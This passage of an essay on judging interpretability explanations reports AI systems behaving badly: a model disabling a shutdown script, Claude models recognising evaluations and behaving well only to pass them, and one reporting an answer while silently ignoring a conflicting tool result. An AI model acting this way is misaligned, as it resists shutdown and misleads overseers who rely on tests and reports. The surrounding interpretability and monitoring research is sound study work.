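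These requirements answer the argument about the rock, but Geiger and colleagues point out that they don't answer Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Interchange interventions already test what would happen if a variable were different, and the mappings already assign separate variables to separate parts of the transformed activations. The theorem is more limited than the rock argument in one respect, because it requires the network to solve the task, and a rock can't answer questions about pairs of objects. However, causal abstraction with unrestricted mappings doesn't rule out any of the algorithms that would solve the task.

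### Which mappings should count

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a strange mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm. If we had the mapping, we could control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts, and they think this is all that implementation should mean. But they say that some true claims of this kind explain little. We almost always want to know what the network will do with inputs we haven't tested, or after further training, and a good mapping should help us predict this.

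Suppose a child solves the puzzle with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results, they should also solve it with arrows pointing up or down, as long as they can tell these apart. If they fail, we would conclude that they had learned something narrower. Similarly, a mapping for $B_1$ should still work when we give the network new kinds of objects. The mappings for the random Pythia models failed this test when the names changed.

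This answer seems right, but it means that whether a network merely implements an algorithm no longer matters very much. The mappings that deserve attention depend on which new cases we care about. Geiger and colleagues expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between kinds of network and task.

Most researchers use only linear mappings, and there is some justification for this beyond convenience. A later layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings reached nearly perfect scores only on the fully trained model, and their scores during training roughly tracked the model's performance. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would get variants of a task right, such as the same question about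 prices in a different currency.

Linear mappings can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and a linear mapping can't separate symbols stored this way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model that stored a variable non-linearly, but that isn't strong evidence that none does, because most researchers look only for linear representations.

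Linear mappings can also find things that aren't there. Suppose neuron $p$ copies a variable that is 0 or 1, but later layers ignore $p$. Neuron $q$ is always 0, but later layers would add any other value of $q$ to the output. The network therefore never uses the variable through either neuron. Now consider a linear mapping to two new coordinates:

$$s=\frac{p+q}{2}\qquad t=\frac{p-q}{2}$$

When the variable is 0, $s$ and $t$ are both 0, and when it is 1, they are both 0.5. Suppose we run the network with the variable at 0 but swap in the value of $s$ from a run where it was 1. Since $p=s+t$ and $q=s-t$, both neurons become 0.5. The output rises by 0.5, as if the network used $s$ to pass on the variable, but our intervention combined a neuron that carries the information with another that affects the output.

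*Parasite Features* (2026) confirms that linear mappings can link unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible mappings create more opportunities for this. In one test, a mapping let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Even exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not show which part of the network represents each variable, according to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026).

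Restricting the mappings to linear ones is therefore a sensible place to start, but it can't replace testing. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their results favoured linear representations, but admitted that they couldn't give a formal reason.

### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the task. The analysis tested so many places that some were bound to seem related by chance, and the researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

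*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks with random weights. Heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relied on can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders can find apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. These explanations can't describe anything the network learned, because a network with random weights hasn't learned anything.

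A simple safeguard is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the explanation scores $T$ on the original, and $B$ randomised copies include $k$ that score at least as well, the chance of such a result from a random network is estimated as

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If seven of 100 copies do as well as the original, this is 8/101, or about 8%. If none do, it is about 1%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to *probes* on BERT, an early language model from Google. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the network. The words of a review already contain a good deal of information about whether it is favourable,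 and a random network preserves much of it. When the probes were trained to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies.

The test sometimes gives a positive result. Probes on a small Pythia model could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Some of this information was present before the first layer, but by the final layers, probes on the trained model did clearly better than probes on copies with randomised layers. This suggests that the model learned something about geography in training, though it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

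Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mappings would fail this kind of comparison because they score perfectly on both trained and random models. But passing it wouldn't show that an explanation is unique, since two incompatible explanations might both score well on the trained network and badly on every random copy.

### Too little evidence or too many causes

Several explanations may fit equally well for two reasons. The first is *underspecification*, which means there isn't enough evidence to choose between them. This mostly affects methods that look for patterns in outputs or activations without intervening. The second is *overdetermination*, which means the network has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, and for overdetermination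 it is to ask more questions about the network.

Its example of overdetermination is a network in which two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. As with the two-route network that showed the need for completeness, a circuit with only $A$ or only $B$ still gets every answer right. We can't choose between these two circuits by simplicity, since they are equally simple and play identical roles. But if the input is 0 and we set $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas someone who thinks that only $B$ matters would predict 0. This rules out the circuit with only $B$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, leaving the one with both parts.

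So the number of acceptable explanations depends on both the network and the questions we ask. Here it was obvious which interventions to try, but in a large network a backup route might operate only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends treating an explanation like a line fitted to data points. Researchers should say which questions it is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them. In the example, before the two interventions, researchers could honestly have reported that either part is sufficient, but not that the mechanism is $A$.

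### One true mechanism or several useful accounts

Realists about explanation think a network runs a particular computation and that researchers should try to identify it. They can point out that the weights determine what the network would do under every possible intervention. If thousands of explanations pass a test, the test may just be too weak. The network with parts $A$ and $B$ had only one acceptable circuit once someone asked the right questions, and $h_1$ in the XOR network turned out to count its inputs.

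Some questions about mechanisms also have definite answers that outputs don't reveal. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty networks learned to track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers tried interchange interventions on every possible set of neurons to find the smallest set that carried the answer at least 90% of the time. This smallest set had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

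Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues point to a precedent in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever suits the problem. Likewise, two explanations of a network would be interchangeable if they made the same predictions for every input and every intervention.

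That is a much stronger condition than agreeing on the cases researchers have tried. Some pragmatists have used a weaker condition to defend linear mappings against the problem with $p$ and $q$. As Méloux and colleagues describe it, they reply that a variable found this way still lets people predict and manipulate the model. This is fair if manipulating the model is the goal. But anyone who used $s$ to monitor the network, expecting the output to change whenever $s$ did, would be wrong on every ordinary input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is sympathetic to pragmatism but warns that researchers can use it as an excuse for vagueness, claiming success on easy tasks and avoiding harder questions about new cases.

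The best-known case for pragmatism in the field is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025. The company's interpretability team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Existing methods also worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and models acting in complicated environments. The team proposed measuring progress with *proxy tasks*, which have a clear result and relate to a real safety goal.

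The team had learned why this mattered from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but it couldn't say what a smaller error meant or how small the error needed to be. It learned more by testing whether the features helped with particular tasks. The autoencoders were good for discovering unexpected things in a model, but often did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

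The team's main example of success is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They could do this without a full account of how the model recognises tests.

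Sometimes the team didn't need to look inside a model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

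*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception. The team wants some researchers to keep pursuing more ambitious goals. One reader objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team agreed that this might be true but thought too many researchers already favoured curiosity-driven work.

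The two sides can agree about individual cases. Often a pragmatist can check directly whether a method worked, as with Gemini, and it matters little whether other explanations fit equally well. The Claude result is harder to interpret, because the 8% is informative only if subtracting the direction mainly stopped the model from recognising tests. If the subtraction also made the model more likely to misbehave for some other reason, the 8% would partly reflect that side effect. Researchers can test for this by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and checking whether misbehaviour rises as much. They have to rule out rival explanations that would change what the 8% means, but they don't have to identify the one true mechanism.

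## Judging explanations by prediction, reconstruction and proof

If thousands of explanations can fit one network, passing a test means little unless the test is hard. Most tests of a stand-in compare its behaviour with the original network's. Researchers can also test an explanation directly, by checking whether someone who has only the explanation can predict the network's activity, rebuild one of its internal states, or prove that the network is accurate.

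### Predicting a neuron from its label

In 2023, OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in GPT-2. A language model was given the passages on which a neuron was most active and wrote a short label for what they had in common. To score the label, a model given only the label and some further text predicted how active the neuron would be on each word. The closer the predictions were to the neuron's real activity, the higher the label scored. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), OpenAI's researchers warned that this score can't distinguish a label that describes what a neuron does from one that describes something merely correlated with it.

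Suppose a neuron activates on any four-digit number that begins with 19 or 20, and its label is "years". We test the label on 1,000 numbers from history books. Of these, 200 begin with 19 or 20, and 190 of the 200 are years. Another 10 numbers are earlier years, such as 1789. Someone using the label would predict activity on 200 numbers and be right about 190 of them, so the correlation between predicted and actual activity is 0.94. We then test the label on 1,000 numbers from a shop's accounts. Again 200 begin with 19 or 20, but only 20 of them are years and the rest are prices. The correlation falls to 0.29.

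More varied test data would reveal this label's flaw. But even a label that correctly describes when a neuron activates might not explain what the neuron does. Neuron $p$ copied a variable that later layers ignored, so it could have a perfect label and still play no part in the network's output. In an interview, the researcher Jason Gross admires OpenAI's project but doubts how far we can trust the labels to describe what the neurons do (Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, 2025).

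### Predicting the model's answers

In a *simulatability* test, a reader, who may be a person or another model, studies an explanation and then predicts how the whole model will respond to a changed input. This is close to de Regt's test of whether people can see roughly what will happen without running the network.

How well an explanation predicts a network's decisions depends on which inputs we change. A reader who knows the bank's one-rule surrogate can predict 95% of the network's original loan decisions. If we switch every applicant's employment status, which the rule ignores, the reader predicts only half of the new decisions correctly.

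A reader who has no explanation and assumes that the bank approves everyone would predict 71% of the original applications correctly and 26% of the switched ones. The rule adds 24 percentage points in both cases. It contains real information, because the network refuses people with very large debts whatever their employment status. But reporting only the improvement would hide that a reader using the rule is wrong about half of the switched applications.

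Comparing readers' predictions with and without the explanation also controls for what they already know. Anyone who knows some geography can predict that Claude will name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, whether or not they have seen an attribution graph. Mistakes are more informative because general knowledge is less likely to predict them. A reader who knew only English would expect GPT-2 small to handle a sentence in which both Mary and John appear twice, while someone who knew the circuit would expect it to struggle.

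### Turning activations into words and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic developed for writing a short text about a model's internal state. The state is the list of activations $h$ at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, while the model reads a particular word. The method uses two modified copies of the model:

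1. The *activation verbalizer* receives $h$ in the middle of a fixed prompt, where a word would normally go, and writes an explanation of it.
2. The *activation reconstructor* reads only this explanation and produces a new list, $\hat h$. It is a shortened copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a close match.

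This procedure doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. Unmodified copies wrote nonsense, so the team first trained both on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be thinking about as it read a text. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of these summaries.

The team measures success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

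$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average scores 0. Suppose a single activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four words. The average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 20. If the reconstructions are 4, 5, 6 and 7, the squared errors add up to 6, so the score is $1-6/20=0.7$. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

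The two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their points. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped to predict known facts about the text or the model's behaviour. Results improved as the autoencoders trained, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model could probably do well on all these tests by reading only the original text. They therefore use the results to compare autoencoders, not to show that the explanations reveal anything that couldn't be guessed from the text.

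### From rabbit to mouse

The team's clearest causal test used a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The explanation of its activations at the line break already mentioned rabbits, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, the researchers edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference $\Delta$. Then they added a multiple of it to the model's real activations at the line break:

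$$h \;\rightarrow\; h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

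This is evidence that the explanation identified something that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the change may just have made that word more likely.

Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and applied the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random change. The edit didn't name the kind of number to give, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

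### Identifying a state without describing it

In its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an internal state without correctly describing what the state does. Similarly, police can use a witness's description of a suspect's shirt to find him in a crowd, but they can't learn from it what he did that night.

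An explanation might describe a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from those two words alone. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words shifted the reconstruction, and by the same amount whether the claim was true or false.

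An experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, supports this argument. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compares an ordinary autoencoder with one whose initial training used summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After both autoencoders were fully trained, a Claude model judged how many of each one's claims were true of the text.

| Initial summaries | Variance explained | Claims judged true |
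|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many true claims. Training for reconstruction reduced the share of the ordinary autoencoder's claims that were true, which had been 21% after the initial training. A likely reason is that Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. An autoencoder whose initial training used only the part of each summary about the end of the text still scored 0.67. Much of the explanation could therefore be wrong without affecting the reconstruction.

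Training did remove some irrelevant material. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed into every summary, the verbalizer learned to repeat it but dropped it early in the next stage of training. An unchanging sentence takes up space without helping to identify anything. False statements that vary with the text can help, so there is less pressure to remove them.

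The share of true claims is higher for larger models. In the same study, 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about general themes were true, compared with 28% for named people or things and 24% for specific details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so comparing scores is a risky way to judge truthfulness.

### How the developers check the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. They warn that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer things that the activations don't contain. They advise reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming them by other methods.

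In one case, Opus 4.6 correctly worked out that a sum came to 491, but a faulty tool then returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and was relying on that answer, and attribution graphs supported this account. In another case, the model replied in Russian to a user writing in English, and the explanations kept referring to the user as Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies.

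The researchers couldn't check as directly whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, so they changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicions. Testing came up more often in the explanations during evaluations than in ordinary use, and tended to come up less when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the activations increased these mentions, and subtracting it reduced them. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations showed signs of test awareness in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those 10, the model's own output never mentioned being tested.

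Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looked might respond in the same way. They also argue that the advice to confirm explanations by other methods fails in the most important cases, because nobody knows the truth about a production model's suspicions or hidden aims.

This seems too pessimistic about interventions, and Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest a useful one. Researchers could edit the part of an explanation that says what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for that part. If it does change, they can apply the difference to the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. This would test a claim about the state's role without knowing the answer in advance, though it wouldn't settle whether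 the state is a belief.

The explanations can also help an investigator before anyone has confirmed them. Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. Anthropic reports that the auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, so most attempts failed either way. In both cases, the auditor could not see the data that had produced the motivation.

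### Proving that a model is accurate

Gross proposes judging explanations by how much they shorten a proof about the model, because he wants a test that an automated system couldn't pass by producing plausible text. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers with one layer and one attention head. They trained 151 of these models to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right about 99.92% of the time on average.

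The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 47 and 40, the shares of attention are roughly 76%, 22%, 2% and 0%, so the models mostly copy 50. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

The aim is to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number $b$:

$$\frac{\text{inputs the model gets right}}{64^4}\;\ge\; b$$

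Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The argument is short, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the computation needed to run the program.

The simplest program tries all $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the cases by 64, so a model that reads 20 numbers would have about $10^{36}$ possible inputs.

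A shorter proof uses the mechanism. The model's scores come from a few separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters, so the program doesn't need to check every sequence separately. It considers simplified sequences that contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For the input 50, 3, 17, 22, the simplified sequences contain 50 and 22, either alone or with 3 or 17. The program assumes the least favourable order and uses the worst result as a limit on how badly the model could do on the original input. There are at most $64^3=262{,}144$ combinations of three numbers to check.

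Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the range of possible numbers. They also built shorter proofs that rely on more of the mechanism.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

With 34 million operations, a program that checked inputs one at a time could check about four and guarantee an accuracy of only about 0.00002%, compared with 95.3% for the cubic proof. The difference measures how much the account of the mechanism contributes. The advantage grows with longer inputs, because the cubic proof would be only about 25 times as long for 20 numbers as for four.

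The team also counted how many separate quantities each proof leaves unexplained. Checking every input leaves about a billion, because each of the 64 scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs counts as a separate quantity. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally left less unexplained, and a more faithful account of the mechanism allowed a tighter guarantee.

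### Errors that add up

All the proofs in the table are about the same models, which get nearly every answer right. The guarantees fall because the account of the mechanism isn't exact. The models also contain small irregularities that seem to do nothing, and a proof has to include them even though they usually cancel out.

Suppose 100 small errors each raise or lower a score by 1, and the right answer leads by 30. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total will usually be around 10, so the model will nearly always answer correctly. But if we can't rule out that all 100 go the same way, the total could be 100, and a proof can't guarantee the answer. The problem gets worse when one part of a network feeds its errors into another. Gross and colleagues found that one method of bounding the errors guaranteed an accuracy of 63%, while a cruder method that took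 about the same amount of computation guaranteed only 0.0003%.

Circuit researchers have to choose what to substitute for the parts of the network they haven't explained, and some choices can make the circuit look better than it is. Researchers writing a proof don't have this choice, because they must assume the worst case for those parts. However, a weak guarantee might mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found an efficient way to prove that some noise is harmless.

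Gross describes several attempts to deal with noise, including training networks further so that they contain less of it. This won't remove every irregularity, because a signal that is noise for one task may be essential for another. He knows of no fundamental obstacle to larger proofs, but they remain difficult. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models, where superposition adds more noise.

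Gross is also trying to turn sparse autoencoders into proofs, using a kind that reads all of a network's layers at once. The proof would first calculate how accurate the network would be if the autoencoder described it perfectly. It would then set an upper limit on how far the description could be from the network's real activations, and on how much that gap could affect the output. This approach directly addresses the map-territory error, because any uncertainty about whether the description matches the network weakens the guarantee.

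In the interview, Filan raises another limitation, that overall accuracy may not be the right thing to prove if we are worried about rare disasters. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows the model to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and those could be the ones that matter. Gross replies that these proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound the damage in each, so researchers can give the dangerous cases more weight. He accepts that the guarantees might then be much weaker.

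### Understanding as compression

The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of understanding suggests why a proof's length might measure how well we understand something. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes his idea that we understand a phenomenon if we can compress our observations into something shorter that lets us reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, a table of a pendulum's positions over an hour might fill many pages, but an equation and a starting position can generate it. A table of random numbers has no shorter description, so by this account there is nothing in it to understand.

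Neuron labels and natural language autoencoders also compress. A label replaces a record of a neuron's activity on a large body of text, and an autoencoder's explanation replaces a long list of activations. But the experiment with false summaries shows that a compressed description can preserve most of the information even when almost nothing in it is true.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that compression isn't sufficient. A zip file is shorter than the original document, but it doesn't generally help anyone understand the document. So they count only compressions that facilitate understanding. This excludes the zip file, but it can't define understanding, because applying it requires already knowing what understanding is. De Regt and Hills can fill this gap by specifying what a person must be able to do with the shorter description.

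### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for other qualities in an explanation besides compression. They wanted a way to choose between explanations after two research teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for what seemed to be the same network. *Evaluating Explanations* draws on several philosophical traditions to list *explanatory virtues*, qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. It treats as especially important simplicity, being *hard to vary*, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that wasn't available when someone devised the explanation.

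The last idea comes from David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where $P(\text{data}\mid E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the observations and $k(E)$ is its complexity. The label "years" fails this test on the shop's accounts. We could patch it to say "years, and prices that begin with 19 or 20", which fits better but is more complicated. The label "four-digit numbers that begin with 19 or 20" fits perfectly, and adding exceptions to it would only make it worse. The claim about softening bad news is very easy to vary if reconstruction is the only test, since a claim about social class might do just as well.

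Simplicity is harder to use as a sign that an explanation is true. The cross-layer transcoder that replaced two steps with a lookup table did this because its training rewarded a kind of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise several kinds, including the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could produce it. They think these can rank explanations differently, and that interpretability researchers still need to agree on a suitable measure.

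They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and usually can't give a useful guarantee without an account of the mechanism. They are more critical of circuit research for studying each behaviour separately and rarely looking for principles that apply to many networks.

### A proof that nobody can follow

A record of every calculation a network performs on an input is a formal proof that the input leads to the network's output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this record is also accurate, causal and open to testing. They still call it a poor explanation because it is no simpler than the network.

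The cubic proof is much shorter, but nobody could work through all 34 million operations themselves. This isn't a serious obstacle to understanding, because people can follow the argument that the program gives a valid guarantee, and they know why it groups the inputs as it does. They can leave the arithmetic to a computer, as they would when adding a billion numbers.

A harder case is a short proof that a machine finds and people can't interpret. Gross thinks that finding a reasonably short proof requires understanding the model. But he counts only the time needed to check a proof, not the time needed to find it, so a proof could include numbers that took a vast search to find and mean nothing to readers. On Wilkenfeld's account, the machine might understand the model if it could use the compressed description to predict new cases. For De Regt, Strevens and Hills, a person who had only checked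 the proof would not understand the model.

Their verdict seems right. That person would have good reason to trust the guarantee, which may be all an engineer needs. They would know that the model has some regularity that makes a short proof possible, but they couldn't say what the regularity was or what would happen if someone changed the model. They would know even less than the oracle's user, who can at least ask new questions.

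Readers could start to understand the model by studying how the proof divides up the inputs. Even those who knew nothing about attention could learn from the cubic proof that the largest number matters and that the order mostly doesn't. They could then reorder the numbers in a few inputs and see whether the model still gave the same answers.

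## When a stand-in justifies a claim about a model's goals

A guarantee of accuracy does not establish what a model's goals are, and this is often what people most want to know before they trust it with anything important. Much of the evidence about goals comes from stand-ins, such as a reward function fitted to the model's choices, a behavioural clone, or a replay of an incident in a simulator. How strongly a good fit supports a claim about the model's goals depends partly on what we mean by a goal.

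### Patterns in behaviour and states that steer it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described three ways to predict what something will do: using the laws of physics, using how its designers meant it to work, or assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the last the *intentional stance*. Nobody could play chess against a computer by working out the voltages in its chips, but a player can anticipate many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really has those beliefs and desires.

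Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains how goals can be real as patterns in behaviour. A pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every point, even if that description contains a few mistakes. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right. Jerry Fodor held instead that beliefs and desires are internal states that represent things and cause behaviour, so a claim about them can be false however well it predicts that behaviour.

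A robot vacuum cleaner might drive straight until it bumps into something, then turn at random. Researchers who don't know how it works might fit a reward function to its movements and find that "clean as much floor as possible" predicts quite well which parts of a room it will have visited after an hour. On Fodor's view, this fit is evidence of a goal, but the evidence is misleading because nothing in the robot represents the floor. Saying that the robot stores a target for clean floor would be a map-territory error. On Dennett's view, the robot has the goal as long as the description keeps predicting what it does, and there is no further fact about the goal to find inside the robot.

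Even on Dennett's view, though, the claim would soon look doubtful, because in a room with one dirty corner, a robot that was trying to clean would head for the corner, while this one would wander as before. Dennett requires the pattern to hold in new situations, so for him too, fitting the cases at hand is only evidence for the claim. His view is enough for people who can test the situations they care about. Those who can't have a practical reason to look for internal states, because two models that behave alike in every available test may behave differently later.

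### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to increase the reward it collects. The networks received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

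At least two descriptions fit an agent that has learned to finish these levels.

| Position of the coin | "Reach the coin" predicts | "Go right" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand end | runs to the end and gets the coin | runs to the end and gets the coin |
| On the ground halfway along | gets the coin | gets the coin by accident |
| On a high platform halfway along | climbs up and gets the coin | runs past underneath |

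If both descriptions predict that the agent will finish a training level 99% of the time, even 100,000 more of these levels can't help us choose between them, because each result is equally likely under both. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent stays capable in new conditions but appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training.

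A success rate alone can be misleading evidence of a model's goals. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, but a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Even if the whole difference came from seeking coins, it would amount to only about 8% of the coins the program missed, and it may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Watching single levels was more informative, because the agent would run past a visible coin and then jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall.

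Changes to the training levels also affect which description fits. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Another team, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the original result and then placed coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level. The agent trained on these levels learned to find coins anywhere in a level.

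There are also alternatives to "go right", such as "go to the tall wall". Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported "go right", at least for the part of the network that chooses the moves. But the part that estimated future reward during training had learned to favour a location rather than a direction, so someone who looked inside the network for its goal could have found two different answers.

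The program that can only move right raises a harder question, because "go right" describes it too. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to decide when talk of goals is worthwhile. They compare how well two kinds of description predict a sequence of actions $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

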